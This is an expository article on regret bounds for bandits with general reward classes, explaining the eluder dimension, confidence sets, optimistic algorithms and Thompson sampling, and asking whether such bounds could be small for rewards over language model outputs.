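# Eluder dimension and decision-estimation coefficients: regret bounds for bandits with general reward classes, and whether they can be small for language

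## Why regret bounds need something other than the number of actions

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one action from a set and sees only the reward for that action, not what the other actions would have given. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, trace the problem to Thompson's work on clinical trials, where a doctor who prescribes one treatment does not see how the patient would have responded to another. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine.

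The same description fits a language model that writes an answer and receives a score for it. The action is the whole text, and there are far more possible texts than anyone could try. A regret bound limits how much reward the model will lose while it learns which answers score well. The standard bounds grow with the number of actions, so they are useless for text. A bound that could apply to text has to use structure in the reward function.

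### The protocol

Fix a set of actions and a number of rounds T. An unknown reward function f⋆ assigns each action a mean reward between 0 and 1. In round t the learner chooses an action aₜ, possibly at random, using everything it has observed so far. It then observes the reward rₜ = f⋆(aₜ) + noise, where the noise averages to zero. If a⋆ is the action with the highest mean reward, the regret is

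Regret(T) = Σ [f⋆(a⋆) − f⋆(aₜ)], summed over t = 1, …, T.

Regret is the total reward lost by not always playing the best action. Each round can lose at most 1, so regret over T rounds never exceeds T. A useful bound grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round approaches zero as T grows.

Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the reward of the action it took. Under full information, it sees the reward of every action in every round. A two-action example from Foster and Rakhlin illustrates the difference. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1/2, while action 2 gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. A greedy learner tries each action once, then always plays the one with the higher average reward so far. With probability 1/4, action 2 gives 0 when first tried. The learner then never returns to it and loses 1/4 in expectation in every later round. Under full information,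 the same learner would soon correct this mistake, because it would keep seeing action 2's rewards even while playing action 1.

In the contextual version of the problem, the learner sees a context before each choice. For a language model, the context is the prompt, and regret compares each answer with the best answer to the same prompt. In *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*, Russo and Van Roy reduce this version to the one without contexts by treating each pair of context and action as a single action and letting the set of available actions change from round to round.

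### The K-armed rate applied to text

Suppose there are K actions and the learner knows nothing about how their rewards relate. The standard algorithm, upper confidence bound (UCB), plays the action with the highest plausible mean reward given the data so far. Its regret over T rounds is of order √(KT), up to a logarithmic factor. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) proves that every algorithm has regret of order at least √(KT) on some instance.

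The rate follows from how long it takes to find the best action. If one action is better than all the others by a margin ε, identifying it takes about 1/ε² samples of each action, or about K/ε² rounds. Nearly all of those rounds add ε to the regret, for a total of about K/ε. When ε = √(K/T), the search takes all T rounds and the regret is about √(KT). *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a lower bound of √(KT)/20.

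Now take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments from which a language model assembles text) and answers 100 tokens long. The number of actions is

K = 50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰.

After a billion rounds, the K-armed rate √(KT) is above 10²³⁹, while the trivial bound T is 10⁹. The K-armed rate is smaller than the trivial bound only when T exceeds K.

A cleverer algorithm would not help. A lemma in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* covers the case of a fixed margin ε, and puts the worst-case regret of any learner at no less than

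Tε · (1 − 1/K − √(ε ln((1+ε)/(1−ε))) · √(T/2K)).

When K is 10⁴⁷⁰ and T is a billion, both subtracted terms are nearly zero for any ordinary ε, so the learner loses almost the full margin in every round, as it would if it had learned nothing.

This is a worst case, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* notes that an algorithm may still have low regret on many other instances. UCB has a better guarantee when the best action leads by clear margins, and for a fixed instance its regret grows only with log T. But that guarantee still depends on K, because it is a sum over all the inferior actions, each contributing about log(KT) divided by the margin by which it falls short of the best.

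The difficulty comes from bandit feedback. Under full information, the exponential weights method, which shifts probability towards actions with good past rewards, has regret of at most √(T ln K / 2). For the texts above, ln K is only about 1,082, so the average regret falls below 0.1 per round after about 54,000 rounds. Foster and Rakhlin attribute the change from logarithmic to polynomial dependence on the number of actions to bandit feedback, and this dependence is manageable when there are only a few dozen actions.

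### What linear structure buys

To avoid regret bounds that grow with the number of actions, we can assume that the true reward function f⋆ belongs to a reward class F, the set of functions the learner considers possible. This assumption is called realizability. If F is restrictive enough, the learner can use the reward of one action to learn about actions it has never tried.

The linear bandit is the standard example. The learner knows a map φ that turns each action a into a list of d numbers, its features. The mean reward is a weighted sum of those features, ⟨θ, φ(a)⟩, with unknown weights θ. Regret is of order d√T up to logarithmic factors, whatever the number of actions.

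Foster and Rakhlin derive this for LinUCB, the linear form of UCB, in a few steps. The learner estimates θ by least squares. Its uncertainty about the reward of action a is at most a product β · w(a), up to constants. Here β² is of order d log T and reflects the difficulty of fitting d unknown weights from noisy data. The other factor is

w(a) = √(φ(a)ᵀ V⁻¹ φ(a)), with V = I + Σ φ(aᵢ)φ(aᵢ)ᵀ summed over past actions,

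and it is small when past actions have already covered the direction in which φ(a) points. Because the learner plays the action with the highest plausible reward, its loss in a round is at most about twice the uncertainty at the action it plays. Every play with a large w(aₜ) adds to V in that direction and so shrinks later values. There are only d directions, and the squares of w(aₜ) therefore sum to at most 2d log(1 + T/d) over all T rounds. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a bound on the plain sum, and multiplying by β gives d√T times a logarithm. The number of actions enters at no step.

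*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (2025) gives a bound with explicit constants for Thompson sampling, an algorithm that plays each action with the probability that it is the best one given the data. For d-dimensional feature vectors inside the unit ball and rewards between −1 and 1, expected regret is at most 2d√(T log(√2 + 4√T/d)) over T rounds, where the expectation also averages over the prior on θ. With 1,000 features and ten billion rounds, the average regret is at most about 0.05 per round. Ten billion scored answers is a lot of feedback, but the bound does not depend on the number of possible texts, so it is the same for a million as for 10⁴⁷⁰.

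The dependence on d is unavoidable in general. *Invariance-Based Dynamic Regret Minimization* (2026) sets out a proof by Lattimore and Szepesvári in which the actions fill the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ and every weight is either +1/√T or −1/√T. The learner cannot reliably detect the signs of weights this small in T noisy rounds, so each of the d coordinates adds regret of order √T. Regret can be somewhat lower when the action set is finite. *An Optimal Algorithm for Linear Bandits* (Cesa-Bianchi, 2011) obtains regret of order √(dT ln K) for K actions and, up to logarithms, d√T for infinitely many. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2019) proves a nearly matching lower bound for K up to 2^(d/2). So with linear structure, the number of actions affects regret at most through its logarithm.

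This result depends on the feature map φ. Foster and Rakhlin mention the penultimate layer of a pretrained neural network as one practical source of features, but the theorem also assumes that the true reward is linear in them.

### Estimation cost and exploration cost

The d in d√T is the product of two factors of √d. One comes from β and reflects the difficulty of estimation, or fitting a function from F to data. The other comes from the sum of the squared w(aₜ) and reflects the added difficulty of exploration, or choosing actions that reveal the reward function.

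Supervised learning involves only estimation, because the learner doesn't have to choose its examples. For a finite class F, log|F| measures how hard estimation is. Least squares on T random examples reaches a mean squared error of order log|F|/T, however many possible inputs there are. For an infinite class, the logarithm of the covering number takes the place of log|F|. The covering number of F at scale ε is the smallest number of functions such that every member of F is within ε of one of them at every action. Linear functions with d weights in the unit ball have a covering number of at most (1 + 2/ε)ᵈ, so its logarithm is about d log(1/ε).

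Regret depends on more than how hard the reward function is to estimate. Modern models fit rich classes of functions well, which deals with the variety of prompts in the contextual problem. The best general rate there is √(KT log|F|), which does not depend on the number of possible prompts. But it still grows with K, the number of possible answers, because generalising across prompts does not by itself let the learner generalise across answers.

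Russo and Van Roy use a simple class to show how much the two quantities can differ. There are n actions and n reward functions, and each function gives reward 1 to a single action and 0 to the rest. We call this the indicator class. For simplicity, there is no noise, and the rewarded action is equally likely to be any of the n.

Rewards in the indicator class are easy to predict. A learner that sees random actions with their rewards, and must predict the reward of the next one, can predict 0 every time and be wrong with probability only 1/n. The VC dimension, a standard measure of how hard a class of 0/1 functions is to learn from examples, is also small. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of zeros and ones. For n of at least 2, the indicator class can produce both a 0 and a 1 on any single action, but never a 1 on two actions at once,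 so its VC dimension is 1.

A bandit learner on the same class has to search for the action that gives a reward. Each failed trial rules out only the action tried. If the learner never repeats a failed action, the rewarding one is equally likely to come at any position in its search, so the learner fails (n − 1)/2 times on average before finding it. Regret therefore grows linearly with n, whereas one round would be enough under full information.

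Russo and Van Roy attribute the mismatch to how the VC dimension treats dependence. It counts two actions in the indicator class as dependent because observing the reward of one could determine the reward of the other. But this happens only when the observed reward is 1, and for large n the reward is nearly always 0. An exploring learner needs a guarantee that its trials will be informative, not just the chance that they might be.

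A small log|F| does not guarantee low regret either. The class has n members, so log|F| is log n, which is about 1,082 if the actions are the 100-token texts from above. Foster and Rakhlin use a close variant in which one action has reward 1 and every other action has reward 1/2, and show that regret is at least of order min(n, T). That rules out any general bound of the form √(T log|F|). If only one text had a nonzero reward, a system that predicted zero for every text would be almost perfectly accurate on random texts but would be no help in finding the rewarded one.

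A general regret bound therefore needs a second quantity in addition to the difficulty of estimating the reward function. This quantity should be about d for linear rewards and about n for the indicator class. Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension for this purpose. What property of F can replace K in general, and could reward functions over text have it?

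## The eluder dimension and the regret bound it gives

Russo and Van Roy replace K with the length of the longest sequence of actions in which no action's reward can be worked out from the rewards of the actions before it. They illustrate this with a politician who wants to hide her position from reporters but must always tell them something new, meaning something that doesn't clearly follow from what she has already said. The length corresponds to the most statements she can make before the reporters know her position.

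Her position corresponds to the reward function f⋆, and each statement to the reward of one action. If F is restrictive, a few rewards determine all the others, and she soon has nothing new to say. If two functions in F can agree on thousands of actions and still disagree on the next one, she can keep saying new things for a very long time.

### Dependence between actions

Fix a precision ε > 0. In the definition of Russo and Van Roy, an action a is ε-dependent on the actions a₁, …, aₙ if every pair of functions f and f̃ in F that satisfies

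√( Σ (f(aᵢ) − f̃(aᵢ))² ) ≤ ε, summed over i = 1, …, n,

also satisfies f(a) − f̃(a) ≤ ε. Otherwise a is ε-independent of them. Independence therefore means that F contains two functions which nearly agree on all the earlier actions and yet differ by more than ε at a.

The eluder dimension dim(F, ε) is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every action is ε′-independent of the actions before it.

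Each repeated play of an action adds a term to the sum under the square root. If the learner has played one action 100 times, two functions can stay within ε of each other on that record only if they differ by at most ε/10 at that action. The phrase "for some ε′ ≥ ε" guarantees that the dimension never rises when ε rises. Li (2021), in *Eluder Dimension and Potential Lemma*, a set of lecture slides on the two papers by Russo and Van Roy, checks this property and notes that the regret proof uses it.

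Unlike the definition of the VC dimension, this definition counts an action as dependent only if the earlier rewards determine its reward, whatever values those earlier rewards take.

### Three classes worked by hand

The first example is K unrelated arms, where F contains every function from the K actions to [0, 1]. For any ε below 1 and any ordering of the actions, each action is independent of its predecessors, because F contains two functions that are equal on all the earlier actions and take the values 1 and 0 on the new one. A list longer than K must repeat an action, and a repeated action is always dependent on its predecessors, because two functions that differ by at most ε at its first occurrence also differ by at most ε when it appears again. The eluder dimension is therefore exactly K, so the general theory recovers the number of actions when there is no structure to use.

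For the indicator class on n actions, again let ε be below 1, and try the actions in the order 1, 2, …, n. Any two functions differ by 0 or ±1 on each action, so if they nearly agree on the earlier actions, they must agree on them exactly. For action k to be independent, one function must equal 1 on k and another must equal 0 on k and on every earlier action. The first is the indicator of k, and the second can be the indicator of any later action, which exists as long as k is at most n − 1.

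The argument fails at the last action. The function for action n is 0 on every earlier action, while every other function gives a reward on one of them, so no other function agrees with it on all the earlier actions. After n − 1 failures, the learner knows that the remaining action gives a reward without having tried it. The eluder dimension is therefore exactly n − 1, although Russo and Van Roy state n. Their figure would be exact if the class also included the function that is 0 everywhere, because n − 1 failures would then leave open whether any action gives a reward. The difference is negligible for large n.

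*Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013), the longer journal treatment of the same theory, uses a version of the indicator class with infinitely many actions to show that some restriction on F is necessary. The actions are the points of the interval [0, 1]. One point, drawn uniformly at random, has reward 1, and the rest have reward 0. Any finite set of trials misses that point with probability 1, so every algorithm has regret T, the worst possible. The eluder dimension of this class is infinite.

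For a linear class in two dimensions, suppose the actions are the unit vectors in the plane and the reward of action a is ⟨θ, a⟩, with θ in the unit disc. Only the difference ρ = θ − θ̃ between two weight vectors matters, and ρ can be any vector of length at most 2. If the two weight vectors agree exactly (ε′ = 0) on the actions (1, 0) and (0, 1), then ρ is zero, so no third action is independent of those two. Li shows that, for linear rewards in any number of dimensions, 0-dependence is the same as linear dependence, so the eluder dimension at ε′ = 0 is the ordinary dimension, here 2.

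With a positive tolerance the sequence can be longer. For example, when ε′ = 0.1, it can consist of the actions (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6), (0, 1).

- The first action is independent of the empty record, because ρ = (2, 0) gives a difference of 2.
- For the second, ρ = (0.1, 1) differs by only 0.1 on the first action and by 0.68 on the second.
- For the third, ρ = (−0.06, 0.2) gives differences of −0.06 and 0.072 on the first two actions. The root of the sum of their squares is about 0.094, which is within the tolerance, but the difference on the third action is 0.2.

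So three actions in the plane are successively independent. No fourth action can follow these three, because any ρ that satisfies the constraint now has length at most 0.1, so it cannot produce a difference larger than 0.1 at any action. If the politician had started with two perpendicular actions, the sequence would have ended at two. She gets a longer sequence by tilting each new action only a little away from the old ones, so that each reveals a little less. Smaller tilts give longer sequences, and for small ε the greatest length grows like log(1/ε).

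The general bound for linear classes comes from the same geometry. Each independent action cuts down the set of vectors ρ that remain possible. To measure the cut, Russo and Van Roy use the determinant of the matrix V = λI + Σ φ(aᵢ)φ(aᵢ)ᵀ, where φ(a) is the feature vector of action a and λ is a small constant that depends on ε′. They show that every independent action multiplies the determinant by at least 3/2. After k actions with feature vectors of length at most 1, however, the determinant is at most (k/d + λ)ᵈ. Exponential growth soon meets a ceiling that is only polynomial in k, and this limits the length of the sequence. If the weight vectors have length at most S, the result is

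dim(F, ε) ≤ 3d · e/(e − 1) · ln(3 + 3(2S/ε)²) + 1.

This bound is of order d log(1/ε). It is loose, allowing sequences of up to 68 actions for the plane with S = 1 and ε = 0.1. But it doesn't depend on the number of available actions, and nearly the same argument covers generalised linear models.

### The confidence set

The regret bound needs a way to say which functions remain plausible after some noisy rewards. Let f̂ₜ be the least-squares fit before round t, the function in F that minimises the total squared error

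Lₜ(f) = Σ (f(aᵢ) − rᵢ)², summed over the rounds i before t.

The confidence set Fₜ contains every function in F whose predictions on the actions played so far are close to those of f̂ₜ:

Fₜ = { f in F : Σ (f(aᵢ) − f̂ₜ(aᵢ))² ≤ β }.

The radius β has to be large enough that Fₜ contains the true function f⋆ with high probability. To find it, compare the squared error of some f with that of f⋆. Write ξᵢ for the noise in round i and D for Σ (f(aᵢ) − f⋆(aᵢ))². Expanding the squares gives

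Lₜ(f) − Lₜ(f⋆) = D − 2 Σ (f(aᵢ) − f⋆(aᵢ)) ξᵢ.

The noise term is typically of size 2σ√D, where σ is the scale of the noise. (The exact condition is that the noise is σ-sub-Gaussian, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation σ.) When D is large, a term of order √D can't cancel D, so a function that is far from the truth on the observed actions must fit the data worse than f⋆ does. Russo and Van Roy prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

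Lₜ(f) ≥ Lₜ(f⋆) + D/2 − 4σ² log(1/δ)

in all rounds at once. Their proof allows the learner to choose each action in the light of earlier rewards, a dependence that standard arguments for independent training examples exclude.

For a finite class, apply this to all |F| functions with δ/|F| in place of δ. The least-squares fit has an error no larger than that of f⋆, since f⋆ was one of the candidates. For f = f̂ₜ the inequality can then hold only if D is at most

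β = 8σ² log(|F|/δ).

This is where the proof uses realizability, because a true function outside F could have a larger squared error than the fit with no limit on D. For an infinite class, the covering number N at some scale α replaces |F|, and rounding every function to its nearest representative adds a term:

β = 8σ² log(N/δ) + 2αT · (8 + √(8σ² ln(4T²/δ))).

With α = 1/T², the second term is negligible for large T. Either way, β is essentially the estimation cost times the noise variance. After t rounds, the average squared gap between f̂ₜ and f⋆ on the actions played is at most β/t, the same rate as in supervised learning. This bound covers only the actions played, so the functions in Fₜ may still take completely different values on the others.

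### Optimism and Thompson sampling

Let Uₜ(a) and Lₜ(a) now denote the highest and lowest rewards that functions in Fₜ assign to action a. Their difference wₜ(a) = Uₜ(a) − Lₜ(a) is the confidence width at a. The optimistic algorithm, which extends UCB to any class F, plays the action with the largest Uₜ(a). As long as f⋆ lies in Fₜ, its loss in that round satisfies

f⋆(a⋆) − f⋆(aₜ) ≤ Uₜ(a⋆) − Lₜ(aₜ) ≤ Uₜ(aₜ) − Lₜ(aₜ) = wₜ(aₜ).

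The first inequality holds because f⋆ lies between the two bounds. The second is the optimistic choice itself: aₜ has the largest upper bound of all actions, a⋆ included. Summing over rounds gives

Regret(T) ≤ Σ wₜ(aₜ).

The best action no longer appears on the right-hand side. If the width is small at the action the learner plays, the learner loses little, even if all it knows about the other actions is that their upper bounds are lower. If the width is large, the learner may lose a lot, but it learns something from the reward, which it couldn't predict. However, an optimistic learner doesn't seek information for its own sake, so it won't play an action it knows to be poor, even when that action would reveal the best one.

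Thompson sampling reaches the same bound without computing any upper bounds. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over F that expresses what the learner believes before it has any data. In each round it draws one function from the posterior, the prior updated on the rewards so far, and plays that function's best action. Given the data, the action it plays and the true best action a⋆ then have the same distribution. They therefore have the same expected upper bound, E[Uₜ(aₜ)] = E[Uₜ(a⋆)], and Russo and Van Roy use this to split the expected loss in round t into

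E[Uₜ(aₜ) − f⋆(aₜ)] + E[f⋆(a⋆) − Uₜ(a⋆)].

When f⋆ lies in the confidence set, the first term is at most the expected width at aₜ and the second is at most zero. The confidence set appears only in the analysis, so the bound holds for the best confidence sets anyone could construct, whereas the regret of an optimistic algorithm depends on the sets it uses.

Thompson sampling has a weaker kind of guarantee than optimism, whose bound holds for every f⋆ in F. Its bound is on Bayesian regret, the average over functions drawn from the prior, so regret could be higher for a particular f⋆. Russo and Van Roy show that using the wrong prior multiplies the regret bound by at most the largest ratio of the correct prior's density to the assumed prior's density. If the assumed prior gives some region of F a thousandth of its correct probability, that factor can be a thousand.

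### How often a width can be large

It remains to bound the sum of the widths, and here the eluder dimension comes in. For linear rewards the confidence set is an ellipsoid, and linear algebra shows how fast it shrinks. A general class has no such geometry. Russo and Van Roy instead count the rounds in which the width at the action played exceeds some ε, and show that their number is at most

(4β/ε² + 1) · dim(F, ε).

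The proof combines two observations about ε-dependence, one on the confidence set and one on sequences of actions.

If the width at aₜ exceeds ε, the confidence set contains two functions that differ by more than ε at aₜ. By the definition of dependence, the sum of their squared differences over any group of earlier plays on which aₜ is ε-dependent exceeds ε². If there are m such groups with no plays in common, the sum over the whole record exceeds mε². But both functions are within √β of f̂ₜ, so they are within 2√β of each other, and the sum is at most 4β. Hence m is less than 4β/ε², so an action with a large width depends on only a few separate groups of earlier plays.

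A long sequence of actions, on the other hand, must contain an action that depends on many separate groups of earlier actions. Suppose we place the actions one at a time into m bins, putting each in a bin whose contents it is ε-independent of, if there is one. Each action in a bin is then ε-independent of those placed there before it, so no bin can hold more than dim(F, ε) actions. Among the first m · dim(F, ε) + 1 actions, at least one therefore can't be placed, and that action is ε-dependent on the contents of every bin.

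Li illustrates this step with linear rewards and exact dependence. If the learner plays the d basis vectors in order for m complete rounds, the next basis vector it plays is a linear combination of the vectors in each round, so it depends on m separate groups.

Both observations apply to the list of plays whose width exceeded ε. If the list were longer than the stated bound, some play on it would depend on at least 4β/ε² separate groups, but a play whose width exceeds ε must depend on fewer than that.

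In the K-armed problem, finding the best action took about 1/ε² samples of each of K actions. In this bound the eluder dimension replaces K, and the learner needs about 4β/ε² samples of each of dim(F, ε) independent actions before the widths fall to ε. The factor β/ε² comes from noise in the rewards. Without noise, β is zero and the width can exceed ε at most dim(F, ε) times.

The proof does not depend on how the learner chose its actions, so the lemma holds for any sequence of actions. The least-squares fit depends only on the actions played and their rewards, not on which other actions were available. Russo and Van Roy point out in their reply to the conference paper's reviewers that an adversary could therefore choose the available actions in each round, provided that the learner sees them before it acts. In the contextual problem, the prompts can thus arrive in any order and need not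 come from a fixed distribution.

### The regret theorem

To get from the count to the sum, sort the T widths from largest to smallest. Write dim for dim(F, 1/T). If the j-th largest width exceeds ε, then at least j widths do, and the counting lemma limits how large ε can be. For j greater than dim, it gives a j-th width of at most

√( 4β · dim / (j − dim) ),

apart from widths below 1/T, which add at most 1 in total. The first dim widths are at most 1 each, since rewards lie between 0 and 1. The others add up to at most 4√(dim · β · T), because the sum of 1/√j over T terms is at most 2√T. The step also uses the fact that dim(F, ε) is at most dim(F, 1/T) for every ε above 1/T, which is what the phrase "for some ε′ ≥ ε" secures.

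With δ = 1/(2T), the rounds in which the confidence set might miss f⋆ add at most 1 more. Russo and Van Roy arrive at

expected regret ≤ 2 + dim + 4√( dim · β · T ).

They state this for the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling, and their conference paper proves a bound of the same form for the optimistic algorithm that holds for each f⋆ separately. Up to constants and logarithms, the leading term is

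√( dim · log N · T ).

The log covering number measures how hard the reward function is to estimate, and the eluder dimension measures how much exploration is needed. The regret bound depends on their product, so a small value of one can't make up for an enormous value of the other.

For linear rewards with d features, the eluder dimension and the log covering number are both of order d log T. Multiplying the square root of their product by √T gives regret of order d√T · log T. Up to the log factor, a theorem for general reward classes therefore recovers the d√T rate of the linear bandit. Russo and Van Roy note that this bound is within a factor of log T of the best possible rate and matches the best linear UCB bound then available.

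For the indicator class without noise, β is zero and the last term vanishes. The eluder dimension is n − 1, and the bound is n + 1. Trying the actions in turn gives an average regret of (n − 1)/2, so the bound is a little over twice the regret of this simple strategy.

For K unrelated arms, the theorem's bound is too large by a factor of √K, up to logarithms. The eluder dimension is K and the log covering number of all functions on K actions is about K log(1/α), so the bound is of order K√T up to logarithms, while the standard rate is √(KT). The extra √K arises because the confidence set puts all K unknown rewards under a single constraint. Russo and Van Roy recover √(KT log T) by using a separate confidence interval for each arm in the same analysis of Thompson sampling.

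These rates hold for every reward function in F, including those where the best actions are nearly tied. In their reply to reviewers, Russo and Van Roy claimed that optimistic algorithms have regret of order log T when there is a clear gap between the best action and the second best, and that the eluder dimension can be used to show this. They did not include a proof, and they called similar results for Thompson sampling more challenging.

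### The bound with its constants

The rate omits constants, which determine whether the bound is informative at realistic values of T. In an example with linear rewards and d = 10 features, each play earns 0 or 1, as when a grader marks an answer right or wrong. The mean reward is f(a) = 1/2 + ⟨θ, φ(a)⟩, where φ(a) has length at most 1 and θ has length at most 1/2. Because rewards lie in [0, 1], the noise scale σ is at most 1/2.

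Take T to be one million. The eluder dimension at precision 1/T is at most

3 · 10 · 1.582 · ln(3 + 3 · 10¹²) + 1 ≈ 1,364.

For β, cover the class at scale α = 1/T. The covering number is at most (1 + 10⁶)¹⁰, whose logarithm is about 138. Adding log(1/δ) = log(2 · 10⁶) ≈ 14.5 and multiplying by 8σ² = 2 gives about 305, and the rounding term adds about 35, so β ≈ 340. The regret bound is then

2 + 1,364 + 4√(1,364 · 340 · 10⁶) ≈ 2.7 million.

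But regret over a million rounds can't exceed one million, so the theorem gives no useful bound at this horizon. The same calculation for longer horizons gives the following values.

| Rounds T | Eluder dimension at most | β | Average regret per round at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1,364 | 340 | 2.7 |
| 10⁷ | 1,583 | 392 | 0.997 |
| 10⁹ | 2,020 | 496 | 0.13 |
| 10¹⁰ | 2,238 | 548 | 0.044 |

The bound first improves on the trivial one at about ten million rounds, and it guarantees an average loss below 0.05 only after ten billion. These numbers are large mostly because the proof is loose. The Thompson sampling bound for linear rewards quoted earlier gives about 0.05 per round for ten features after a million rounds, on a reward scale twice as wide. The general theorem needs about ten thousand times as many rounds to guarantee a similar loss. The 1,364 for a class with ten free parameters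 is the product of 10, a constant of about 4.7 and a logarithm of about 29.

Actual regret can be much lower than the bound. Russo and Van Roy simulated a linear problem with ten unknown weights and 100 actions over 1,000 rounds, and averaged 5,000 runs. A linear UCB algorithm with a rigorously derived confidence bound had a total regret of 339.7. A second UCB algorithm, designed for Gaussian rewards, had 198.7, and Thompson sampling had 97.5. When they tuned the width of the confidence intervals by hand instead of deriving it, the regret of UCB fell to 68.9, below that of Thompson sampling. UCB had performed poorly because the provable confidence sets were too wide. Tuning a single parameter can correct this for a class as simple as this one, but a complicated class may have no obvious parameter to tune.

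A bound with such constants is most useful for showing which properties of F make the required feedback grow, and how fast. If the eluder dimension is a few thousand, learning may be possible with a large but conceivable amount of feedback. If it is close to the number of possible texts, improving the constants will not make the bound useful.

### What the algorithms have to compute

The theorem counts rounds of feedback and leaves out computation. To choose one action, the optimistic algorithm must solve

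maximise f(a) over all actions a and all functions f in Fₜ.

Russo and Van Roy concede that this may be "exceptionally difficult" for many natural confidence sets. With linear rewards, the maximisation over f has a closed form, the estimated reward plus √β times the w(a) of LinUCB, but the maximisation over actions can still be hard. When the actions fill a polytope, a region bounded by flat faces, Russo and Van Roy observe that the optimistic step is an NP-hard quadratic optimisation problem, so no efficient method for it is known or expected. Thompson sampling on the same problem only has to maximise one linear function over the polytope, which standard linear programming does quickly.

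Neither problem is easy for rewards over text. If F is a class of neural networks, the learner would have to search jointly over network weights and all possible texts for the highest predicted reward, while keeping f in Fₜ, which means keeping its predictions on all past answers close to those of the least-squares fit. Thompson sampling removes the search over functions but requires a draw from the posterior. For posteriors with no simple form, Russo and Van Roy suggest Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for approximate sampling. They acknowledge that for complex classes it can be hard even to specify a sensible prior. After the draw, the learner must still find the text that the sampled function rates highest. A small eluder dimension would show that the rewards contain enough information to learn from, but it would not provide a practical way to use that information to choose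 texts.

### Reinforcement learning

A bandit problem is a reinforcement learning problem in which every episode ends after one action. In general reinforcement learning, an action also changes the state of the environment, and a poor early choice can make good later ones unavailable. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) extends the analysis to this setting by bounding the regret of Thompson sampling, assuming the learner has a known class for the rewards and another for the transitions between states.

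*Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* replaces the explicit model of the environment with a class of value functions, which predict the total future reward of taking an action in a given state. The regret bound depends on the eluder dimension and log covering numbers of that class, not on the number of states. The analysis replaces realizability with a stronger condition, that for any estimate of the next state's value, the immediate reward plus the expected next value is a function in the class. The algorithm adds the confidence width to its value estimates as a bonus for exploration. A width computed from all the past data would make the bonus too complicated for the proof, so the algorithm uses a small sample in which the most informative state-action pairs are the most likely to be kept. Computing the width is still a constrained optimisation problem, with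 a closed form when the class is linear.

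## Which reward classes have a small eluder dimension

The regret theorem is useful only for reward classes whose eluder dimension is small. The dimension is small for linear rewards, of order d log(1/ε), but not for the indicator class. Researchers have determined whether it is small for only some of the classes in between.

### Generalised linear models

The smallest step beyond linear rewards is to pass the linear score through a fixed increasing curve g, the link, so that the mean reward is f(a) = g(⟨θ, φ(a)⟩). In the logistic model the link is the sigmoid, g(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which turns any score into a probability. For such classes Russo and Van Roy prove that

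dim(F, ε) is at most of order d · r² · log(h/ε),

where h is the steepest slope of the link over the range of possible scores, and r is h divided by the flattest slope.

The factor r² comes from converting between rewards and scores. Suppose two weight vectors give rewards that agree to within ε on the earlier actions. If those actions lie where the link is flat, the two scores can differ by up to ε divided by the smallest slope. On a new action where the link is steep, the same difference in score becomes a difference in reward of up to rε. In the linear case, every independent action multiplied the determinant of V by at least 3/2. With a curved link, the same argument guarantees a factor of only 1 + 1/(2r²), so a sequence can be about r² times as long before the determinant reaches its upper bound.

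For the sigmoid on scores between −5 and 5, the slope is 0.25 at 0 and about 0.0066 at the ends, so r is about 37.6 and r² is about 1,400.

| Scores between | Rewards between | r | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | 0.12 and 0.88 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| −5 and 5 | 0.007 and 0.993 | 37.6 | 1,414 |
| −10 and 10 | 0.00005 and 0.99995 | 5,507 | 3.0 × 10⁷ |

If scores run from −S to S, r grows like eˢ/4. The regret bound scales with the square root of the eluder dimension, so it is larger than in the linear case by a factor of r, and is of order r · d√T up to logarithms. The learner therefore needs r² times as many rounds to reach the same average regret.

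These bounds also apply to other classes that we can rewrite in the same form. A polynomial, for example, is linear in its monomials, although a cubic in 100 variables has 176,851 of them. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) includes a proof that the linear bound is tight up to constants, but lists as an open question whether the factor r² is necessary.

### How much of the slope factor is real

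For the logistic model there is now a partial answer. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, prove that the dimension must eventually grow exponentially in S. They measure the distance between a candidate function and the truth by the expected excess log-loss, which is how much worse the candidate predicts outcomes than the true function does. Let b be the smaller of d − 1 and S rounded down. For every S of at least 4 and every precision ε up to 1/8, they construct a logistic class whose dimension is at least

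(d − 1)/(4b) · exp(b/4300).

This bound is very weak at realistic values of S. When S = 5 and d is at least 6, the exponential factor is 1.001 and the bound is about a twentieth of d − 1. The bound exceeds d − 1 only when S is above about 53,000.

The constant 4,300 makes the result look weaker than it is, because it comes from applying the general theorem at S = 4, the shortest range the theorem covers. For long ranges the theorem gives an exponent close to S/40, so exponential growth is unavoidable in the limit. But the bound only passes d − 1 at an S of about 290, and a score of −290 corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻¹²⁶. We therefore can't use it to determine how much of the factor of 1,400 at S = 5 is real.

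The growth matters most for first-order regret bounds, which promise less regret when the best action rarely goes wrong. Suppose each action has a cost between 0 and 1, and the best action has mean cost η⋆. A first-order bound has the form

Regret(T) ≤ √(T · η⋆ · Γ) + Γ′,

where Γ and Γ′ depend on the class and the problem. If the best action has a score near −S, then η⋆ is about e⁻ˢ and the first term should be tiny. But when Γ contains an eluder dimension that grows exponentially in S, the growth can cancel the benefit of the small η⋆.

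Bakhtiari and colleagues avoid this with a localised eluder dimension. The ordinary definition allows any tolerance ε′ of at least ε, while the localised version also requires ε′ to be at most some σ. A small σ leaves only candidates that almost match the true function on the earlier actions. Moving a score by u changes the slope of the sigmoid by a factor of at most e^|u|, so the slope changes little near the true function and the class behaves almost like a linear one.

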